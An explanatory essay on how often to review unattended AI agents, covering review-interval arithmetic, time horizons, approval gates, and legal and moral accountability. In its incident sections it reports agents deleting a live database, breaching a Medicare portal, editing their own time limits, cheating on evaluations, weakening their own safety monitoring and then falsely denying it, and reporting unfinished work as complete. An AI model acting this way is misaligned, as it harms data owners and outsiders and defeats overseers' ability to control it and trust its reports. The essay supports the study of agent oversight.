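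Damage also tends to grow faster as later work builds on an error. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If damage grows with the square of the time, so that an error costs $100 after one hour and $400 after two, the best interval in the example falls from 5.5 hours to 2.8.

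A reviewer who overlooks errors should review more often. If she finds half of the live errors at each review, an error lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval, and the best interval is 3.2 hours. Under the escalation rule, a poor reviewer is worth calling less often. The results differ because she gets no second chance to stop a harmful action she has approved, while an error she overlooks is still there at the next review. The extra reviews help only if she has a fresh chance of noticing the error. If she missed it because her tests do not cover it, repeating them will not help.

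### Actions that a later review cannot repair

If an agent permanently deletes data once every 1,000 hours on average, at a loss of $50,000 each time, the expected loss is $50 an hour whether the supervisor checks every ten minutes or once a month. Checking sooner might stop the agent from deleting something else, but it can't undo the first loss. Preventing that loss requires a safeguard that acts before the deletion or makes it reversible.

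An approval gate requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, an agent that takes 360 actions an hour needs approval for about three of them. At $4 a question, the gate costs about $12 an hour. A supervisor who catches 90% of harmful actions prevents $45 of the expected $50 loss. One who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, prevents less than $7, which is less than the gate costs, so an automatic check before the action would be better.

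Limiting the agent's access avoids the question. An agent without the password to a production database cannot delete it, even if it is sure the user wants it deleted. This works only if the agent cannot lift the limit itself. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a 2024 case in which Sakana AI was testing a system that automates scientific research. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who relies on a timeout to end an unattended run should store it where the agent cannot edit it.

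If an action can be undone for a limited time, a reviewer who catches an error within that time can prevent a permanent loss. For example, deleted files might stay recoverable for 30 days, or a company could hold an agent's outgoing emails for an hour before sending them. The interval between reviews then has to be shorter than the recovery period, even if the formula gives a longer one. Other actions, such as showing confidential data to a stranger, have no recovery period.

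### How long agents now work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, which METR usually estimates by paying people to do the task. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

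OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how many of the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents were completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the mix of tasks also changed and researchers may have learned what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These tasks need different review intervals, with a shorter one for writing the code.

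OpenAI's 50% point is far below 27 hours on the October figures. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the middle of the two bands, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's work are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports Naam's figures for those internal horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

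Naam's title overstates the case, since the two sets of figures describe different work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's task may depend on conversations the agent never saw. OpenAI's measure also counts a run as a success only if the agent finishes without intervention, even a small hint. For a supervisor who delegates her own messy work, OpenAI's figures are still the better guide.

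Agents at OpenAI ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays), and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. A researcher who did nothing but review for eight hours would have ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. If she reviewed after every 5.5 hours of agent work, she would do about eight reviews a day, which would take almost three hours at twenty minutes each. Quicker reviews would be risky, because some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

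OpenAI called these agents an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system.

### Why a 50% horizon is not a safe unattended stretch

A 27-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects reading the horizon as the time a supervisor can leave an agent alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and one that works six times as fast gets through 27 hours of human work in four and a half hours.

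The agent fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, and requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon quickly. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of task length increases. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, the same curve gives the other lengths in the table.

| Chance of success | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
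| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is little more than a guess. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models from 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. The true 99% horizon could therefore be much longer or shorter than eight minutes.

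Even the 50% figure depends on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This makes the trend more reliable for forecasting next year's models than the horizon is for deciding how long to leave a current model unattended.

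An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who knows which tasks are in each group can leave the agent alone on some, watch it closely on others, and avoid rerunning it on those it always fails.

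AI systems sometimes pass tests by cheating, so a recorded success may not be real. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. A supervisor who checks only whether the tests passed can also be misled, and doesn't have METR's reviewers to search the record for cheating.

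Still, a horizon can give a first estimate of λ. If failures occurred at a constant rate and half of all 27-hour tasks failed, the agent would start about 0.026 errors per hour of human work, or 0.15 per hour of its own time at six times human speed. With c = $30 and d = $100, the best review interval is about two hours. With OpenAI's 2.2-hour horizon, it is about 34 minutes. Both estimates assume that every failure is an error that does $100 of damage an hour, which greatly overstates the harm from a patch that does not work and greatly understates the harm from a leak of customer records.

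As models improve, the best interval between checks grows more slowly than their horizon. If doubling the horizon halves the error rate, the best interval grows by a factor of only 1.4. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the interval would then double every 7.2 months, but only if the agents did not also become faster or gain access to more valuable systems.

### What went wrong between checks

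In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no changes without permission. He learned of the deletion soon afterwards, when he questioned the agent, so an earlier review could have done little. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

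No software enforced Lemkin's instruction. A gate on destructive commands would have prevented the deletion, and so would limiting the agent to a test copy of the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Publication dates don't show how long staff took to notice a case, which is the delay that matters for supervision. Staff may have noticed a June case that became public in October within an hour or only after weeks. For instance, OpenAI's own research infrastructure was breached during a security evaluation on 19 July. A November forum post by dprkay (2026) linked to the company's report on the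 breach, but the gap of nearly four months doesn't show how quickly OpenAI noticed it.

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened their own safety monitoring. These cases are harder for a reviewer because an agent that weakens its monitoring extends the time it runs unattended without anyone deciding that it should. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, so a supervisor who asked it for a summary would have been reassured. Requiring approval for any change to the monitoring settings would have helped, as would an alarm that the agent could not disable and that sounded when the monitoring stopped reporting.

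The longest known delay was in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, nine to seventeen weeks later depending on the exact dates. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

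The government went those weeks without knowing about the breach, though OpenAI may have known for part of that time. A rule confining the agent to approved sites could have prevented the breach. A daily review of the outside systems the agent had contacted could have revealed it within a day or so, but that would have helped the government only if someone had then told it. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance what counts as an incident and how people report it, which is more relevant to this delay than the time between reviews.

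The Medicare case also shows a gap in the formula, because a company that sets its own review interval will naturally count only the damage to itself. If an error does three times as much damage to outsiders as to the company, the true d is four times the company's figure and the best interval is half as long. Liability for the damage to outsiders would give the company a reason to review more often.

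### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Their report, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, compares auditing work after it is finished, monitoring it while it happens, and steering the agent beforehand with instructions and limits. In the formula, auditing takes c every T hours, monitoring makes T very short, and steering lowers λ.

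In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds, then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. An audit that only compares results with the right answer would have missed the fault, no matter how often they ran it.

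Auditing the whole process takes more time. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer consists of two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The laboratory's best example of monitoring is a simple graph. An agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines do not alternate, something has gone wrong before the labelling begins.

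A glance at a graph like this takes seconds, so checks can be more frequent. If a check costs 30 cents instead of $30, the best interval in the earlier example falls from 5.5 hours to 33 minutes, and the total cost falls from $11 an hour to $1.10. These figures assume that the glance catches everything, but a glance at Ryo's graph can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks right. Full audits are therefore still necessary, though cheap checks allow them to be less frequent.

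Passi and Singh present the graph as an example of live monitoring, although the team normally examines runs afterwards instead of watching agents at work. The graph shows what a useful warning sign looks like, but not how reliably a busy person would respond to one in the middle of a run. Experience with permission prompts is not encouraging on that point.

The team disagreed about how much to steer the agent. For some tasks, a short prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. For others, a longer prompt added intermediate steps and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" to the agent, so that its success would be weak evidence of its ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run.

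A supervisor who wants the work done has no reason to worry about smuggling guidance into her instructions. If she writes "average each fly first, then the group", that one sentence probably prevents the single-fly error. But she has to think of it first, and the error surprised even people who analyse flies professionally. She can learn what to write from audits, because each error they uncover can become an instruction for the next run.

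Passi and Singh consider all of these practices necessary. Their evidence comes from close observation of one laboratory and includes no catch rates, so it cannot show how to divide an hour among the practices. It is still a reason not to spend the whole hour on finished results, which they find are the focus of most research and many agent products.

### Loosening supervision in stages

An organisation can supervise an AI system closely at first and lengthen the intervals between reviews as the system builds up a good record, an approach sometimes called earned autonomy. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages.

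| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews prescriptions after the system has issued them |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

The pilot moves from an approval gate to complete auditing and then to partial auditing. Throughout, the system may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

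A little probability shows how much evidence each stage can provide. If the system makes errors at a true rate p, the chance of n correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely. For small p, this gives

**upper bound ≈ 3 / n.**

After 100 patients without an error, the physician can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 3%, and after 500, below 0.6%. A single error among the 500 would raise that upper bound to about 0.9%.

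Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. It may well be for a cream that irritates the skin. In the folder example, asking a good reviewer was worthwhile whenever the chance of harm was above 0.09%. Showing that an agent stays below that level takes about 3,300 deletions without a mistake, and showing that it stays below one error in 100,000 takes 300,000. A clean record is therefore a practical way to justify less supervision of frequent decisions with modest stakes, but it is little use for rare decisions that could be disastrous, which should keep their gates.

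The bound is on the actual error rate, but the physician can count only the errors she notices. If she catches half of them, 100 cases with no noticed errors support a bound of 6% instead of 3%. Some errors also take time to show. A bad reaction may appear weeks after the prescription, when the pilot has already moved to its next stage.

A weekly sample is better at detecting large increases in the error rate than small ones. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and recognises every error. If the error rate suddenly rises to 5%, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. If it rises to 1%, the chance is 18%, and she will need five or six weeks on average to see the first one. A smaller sample therefore delays discovery, just as a longer interval between reviews does.

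The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and that future patients resemble past ones. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a second condition that makes the usual treatment unsuitable. The first 500 patients will include about five of them. Even if the system treats all five correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for such patients is 45%. The overall figure of 0.6% doesn't show this because the other 495 patients were easy. A system that meets a new kind of case should go back to an earlier stage for those cases, even if it keeps its freedom for the rest.

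A new version of the underlying model weakens the evidence for every kind of case at once. The 500 clean prescriptions came from the old version, and the new one may make errors that the old one never made, even if it is better on average. Strictly, n returns to zero, and at ten patients a day, reaching 500 again takes 50 days. METR added measurements for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to its list in the 65 days between 4 February and 10 April 2026. An operator who adopted new models at that pace and restarted the count each time would hardly ever get beyond the second stage.

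It takes less work to run the new version on the old cases and have the physician review only the prescriptions that differ. This works for a decision that depends on a fixed set of facts, such as a patient's answers and photographs. It works less well for an agent that acts over many steps, because after its first different action, the old record no longer shows what would have happened next.

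## Who answers for what a system did unwatched

Shavit and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys her an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and she notices too late for a refund. They use the example to show that several parties could have prevented the same mistake. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the shopping agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let the agent buy anything, and the airline could have asked for a human to confirm the sale, so each of the four can blame the others.

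The word "responsible" can mean four different things. To *cause* a harm is only to contribute to it, as the agent and all four parties did. Someone is *to blame* if she did wrong without a good excuse. Someone who *owes an explanation* must give her reasons when an affected person asks, even if she did nothing wrong. And someone can *owe compensation* without being to blame, as an employer often does when an employee carelessly injures a customer.

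A company that runs a shopping agent might owe a user a refund and an explanation for what the agent did, even if none of its employees deserves blame. The agent can cause harm but can't answer for it, because it has no money and no legal standing. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

### Knowledge and control

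People usually blame someone only if she knew or should have known what she was doing, and could have acted differently. A nurse who gives a drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks the knowledge, and a driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks the control. Episodic supervision makes both conditions harder to meet, because the person on duty does not know which commands the agent is running while it is unattended and cannot stop one she has not seen. If the agent stops at an approval gate and calls her, she regains some control, but she may have only one line of text to judge by.

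The people who set up an agent and its supervision decide in advance what the agent can access, which actions need approval, how long it runs between reviews and how many agents each supervisor has. They make these choices without time pressure, and often with error rates in front of them. A manager who gives an agent the password to a live database can know that agents sometimes delete databases, even if she does not know that this one will.

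Under negligence law, that kind of general knowledge is enough. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. This is close to the escalation rule. In the folder example, at a 1% chance of harm, a $4 question to a good reviewer prevents $45 of expected loss, so a company that left the question out would fail Hand's test. If its only reviewer catches 5% of harmful actions, the question prevents just $2.50 of expected loss and leaving it out is reasonable, though relying on that reviewer may be unreasonable. The loss in Hand's test must include harm to outsiders, which companies tend to leave out of their own calculations.

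### Too little blame and too much

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual link between making or operating a machine and being responsible for it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides what it does, and an operator who follows the manual can predict its behaviour. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so its maker cannot fully predict it and its operator may be unable to correct it. Matthias reasoned that if nobody has enough knowledge and control, holding anybody responsible is unjust, and society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

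This conclusion follows only if blame requires foreseeing the particular act. A dog owner who leaves the gate open is to blame when the dog bites a passer-by, even if she could not have predicted which one. Much of the harm agents do is familiar, such as deleted files and leaked records, and for that harm Matthias's gap is small. The gap is larger for new kinds of harm, or for harm that arises when several companies' systems interact in a way none of the companies could have tested. In those cases there may be nobody to blame, but somebody can still owe the victim an explanation and compensation.

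Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the automated systems had given them confusing information.

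Matthias asked who deserves blame for an accident and Elish asked who gets it, so both can be right about the same case. Approval gates make Elish's problem worse because they record who approved each action. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command. Had those commands run, each log would have shown who permitted the damage, but probably not who decided how many prompts that person would face. When so many people make the same mistake, the design of the task explains it better than individual carelessness.

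The nearest human can still deserve blame. A supervisor who had the time, information and power to stop a harmful action but did not bother to look has no good excuse. A fatal crash in 2018 was hard to judge because the supervisor was distracted and a company had made her distraction more dangerous.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Uber had asked her to watch the road, take over if the car did something wrong, and keep an eye on a screen of diagnostic messages. Her job was a form of constant guidance because it required her to watch the whole journey.

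The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

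The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. The warning to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, enough time for the car to travel about four metres. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down for much of the trip. The board concluded that she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to the programme and had been checking work messages. The board said that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

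It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. If two people each look away 10% of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away only 1% of the time. Uber required Vasquez to watch the car constantly but rarely checked whether she did, though it could have reviewed recordings of its drivers at work.

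In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its findings, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

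Vasquez bore some of the responsibility if the board was right that she was looking at her phone, because she could have watched the road. But most of the danger would have remained with a different driver. Some drivers will look away, and Uber's decisions determined what would happen when one did. Those decisions also applied to its whole test fleet, while she could endanger people with only one car.

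Uber paid compensation and the investigators obtained an explanation, but only the driver was convicted. Her duty to watch at all times did not prevent the crash, and it gave prosecutors an obvious defendant. Proving a crime by a company is usually harder, because there may be no single employee who made, or fully understood, all the decisions that together created the danger.

### Control without constant watching

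If having a person in the driver's seat doesn't guarantee control, control must depend on something else. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful human control over autonomous systems*. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behavior would change if those reasons did. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

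A system can track some reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues repeat an example of a self-driving car that responds to every immediate reason by braking, merging and yielding correctly. But it ignores its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly, which should shape the whole trip.

The Uber car met neither condition well, although it had a human at the wheel. Everyone involved had an overwhelming reason not to hit a pedestrian, wherever she crossed, but the software did not respond to that reason when she was away from a crosswalk. On tracing, an engineer who knew about the one-second delay was better placed to answer for it than the driver was. An agent that works alone for two hours can meet both conditions, so meaningful human control is compatible with episodic supervision. But the conditions are hard to apply because they don't specify whose reasons count or how to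 check that a system tracks them.

Baum and colleagues try to fill this in with *anticipatory oversight*, in which a person controls an agent mainly by setting limits before it acts and inspecting its actions afterwards. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must call her. The reasons that count come from her role. A research leader, for instance, has a duty to her students even when she does not feel like seeing them.

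One example is an agent that handles a leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines a number of meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full calendar. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have taken the available time. The leader would probably have approved each refusal if the agent had asked her about it separately. She discovers the problem only when she reviews the whole week, and then she adds a rule that protects time for students.

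#### Explanations without fault

On this account, the leader owes a neglected student an explanation even if she could not have foreseen the problem. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity with a harm she could not foresee. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener, who argues that the leader had an earlier opportunity when she could take precautions against that type of harm, which is itself a way of responding to the reasons against it.

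In her answer, she might justify what happened by showing that the refusals were right, or admit that they were wrong but offer an excuse, for example that she could not reasonably have known about the pattern. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. Who has to answer depends on where the arrangement failed.

| What happened | Who must answer | Is that party to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| The limits were reasonable, the agent kept to them, and harm occurred anyway | The person who set the limits | No |
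| She set careless limits or skipped the inspection | The same person | Yes, unless she has an excuse |
| The limits were reasonable, but the system could not apply them or did not obey them | The company that provided the system | Possibly; it may be a malfunction that is nobody's fault |

More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues insist that the provider's responsibility does not reduce the leader's. They see an abundance of responsibility where Matthias saw a gap, and consider abundance the easier problem because the only remaining question is whom to ask first.

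That is persuasive for explanations but less so for compensation, where the total is fixed and every party has a reason to let another pay. Baum and colleagues leave the question of compensation open. Their account could also enlarge the moral crumple zone, since it requires the person nearest the agent to answer for it even when she did nothing wrong. They would reply that asking her for an explanation is not the same as blaming her. The distinction is sound, but employers and newspapers do not reliably observe it.

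Baum and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. An organisation can produce written limits and inspection records as a ritual, without anyone exercising control. The work takes time and attention, and a person without support will fail at it. Luck also plays a part, because nobody can tell in advance whether a supervisor's rules will cover the cases that turn out to matter. The most serious limitation is that the account covers only a single person supervising her own agents and excludes supervision by institutions. That leaves out Uber, Waymo and hospitals, where one employee may write the limits, another may answer the agent's questions and a third may read the logs. To cover such cases, the account would need to explain how these employees' duties fit together.

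Baum and colleagues also argue that people should postpone using an agent for high-risk work if they cannot express their limits in a form it follows, inspect its conduct against those limits and revise them promptly. They suspect that current agents do not meet these conditions, and cite a study of agents in live use that catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. The study shows that these failures happen, but not how common they are or that no current system is good enough, so the case for postponement has to be made separately for each system.

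### From a log to an answer

In one of the tests of automatic checks described earlier, an agent proposed to delete a colleague's old files and the check allowed it. Suppose this happened in a real company, and the colleague found the files gone and wanted to know who was responsible. Whether she gets an answer depends on arrangements made before the deletion.

A record must show who authorized the agent to delete files, in which folders and until what date. A password shows that the agent was able to delete them, not that it was allowed to. The log must then connect the deletion to that authorization, so that a reader can trace the missing file to the command, the instruction behind it and the person who gave the instruction. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving every agent an identifier that can be traced to its user, at least for high-stakes dealings with outsiders.

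A named person who can be contacted must also have been able to stop the agent. The user alone may not be enough, because they could be asleep or unwilling to stop it. Shavit and colleagues propose that the company running the agent, or the operator of the data centre, should be able to shut it down as well. They add that stopping an agent can also cause harm. If an agent is stopped after sending two of five meeting invitations, two people will expect a meeting that may never happen. Before it sends any invitations, the agent should therefore prepare a message that can go to those already invited if it is stopped.

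The last requirement is that the damage can be repaired. The colleague needs somebody who can restore the files, a way to reach that person and enough time for the repair. If the company keeps backups and logs for 30 days and she is away for six weeks, they may be deleted before she knows she needs them. Prompt notice matters for the same reason. The Australian government, for example, learned of the Medicare breach months after it happened.

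#### The reduced-supervision paradox

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, and that accountability then depends more on the controls that replace their watching. They call this the *reduced-supervision paradox*. Someone still has to do the checking, whether in advance by limiting the agent's authority, during the run by recording and interrupting it, or afterwards by examining and repairing the results.

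The study examined 63 public documents about agents to see how well these controls are documented. It did not test any products. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, one researcher recorded whether it described a given control clearly, partly or not at all.

| What the document described | Clearly | Partly |
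|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| The limits of its authority | 17 | 38 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The documents were much better at describing what agents can do than at describing how anyone can stop, check or reverse their actions. The only clear description of a way to challenge an action came from general work on AI design, not from an account of an agent. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but they seldom explained how those people would learn what had happened or get it corrected.

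These figures are weak evidence about the controls that companies actually have, because a research paper on a new coding agent has no particular reason to describe a complaints procedure. The 17 other sources showed a similar pattern, with 11 clear descriptions of tools and one of a checkpoint, but that is a small group. The high numbers in the last column add uncertainty, since forty documents mentioned some kind of review without making clear when it happened or what it covered, and a second researcher might have classified several of them differently. Shi and DiFranzo limit their claim to what the public can see.

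Within that limit, the main argument holds. A complete log does not guarantee a remedy. The colleague could receive every command the agent ran and still have no one to restore her files. Recording more would not help her, and it could expose other employees' messages and data to people who do not need them. She needs a short account of the one action that affected her, what authorized it, and who can put it right. Outsiders often get much less. The seven robotaxi companies that answered Senator Markey would not disclose how often their remote staff step in.

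### What the rules require

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that tidies a code repository would normally fall outside the requirement. *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

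None of this requires a person to approve each action, so Article 14 permits episodic supervision where the risks allow it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters because two people who each independently catch 60% of false matches will together catch 84%, but only 60% if the second simply trusts the first.

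A nominal approval should not satisfy Article 14, because someone who approves everything is not effectively overseeing the system. This may be hard to enforce in practice. Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system, to make good oversight possible. A separate article requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign the work to competent people. The supervisor must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch, so a provider could supply excellent controls to a deployer whose staff approve everything without checking.

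Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight compatible with Article 14. The deployer would write the limits, and the provider would build a system that can follow them. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing detailed limits for an agent could count as such a modification.

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed it. Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, apply to a first group of systems from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says that group covers the uses listed in the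 Act's third annex, such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Companies that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

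#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This would cover an agent that refuses loans, but not one that deletes test files. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

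Those exceptions permit episodic supervision, in which a human steps in when the affected person asks. Outside them, a human has to take part in every significant decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered how real that part must be in a case it decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

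The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another formally make the decision. Because the test is what determines the decision, an employee's signature does not make it a human one if she almost always follows the score. European data protection authorities had already issued similar guidance, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. The court did not say how often a reviewer must depart from the score, and an accurate score might give her little reason to.

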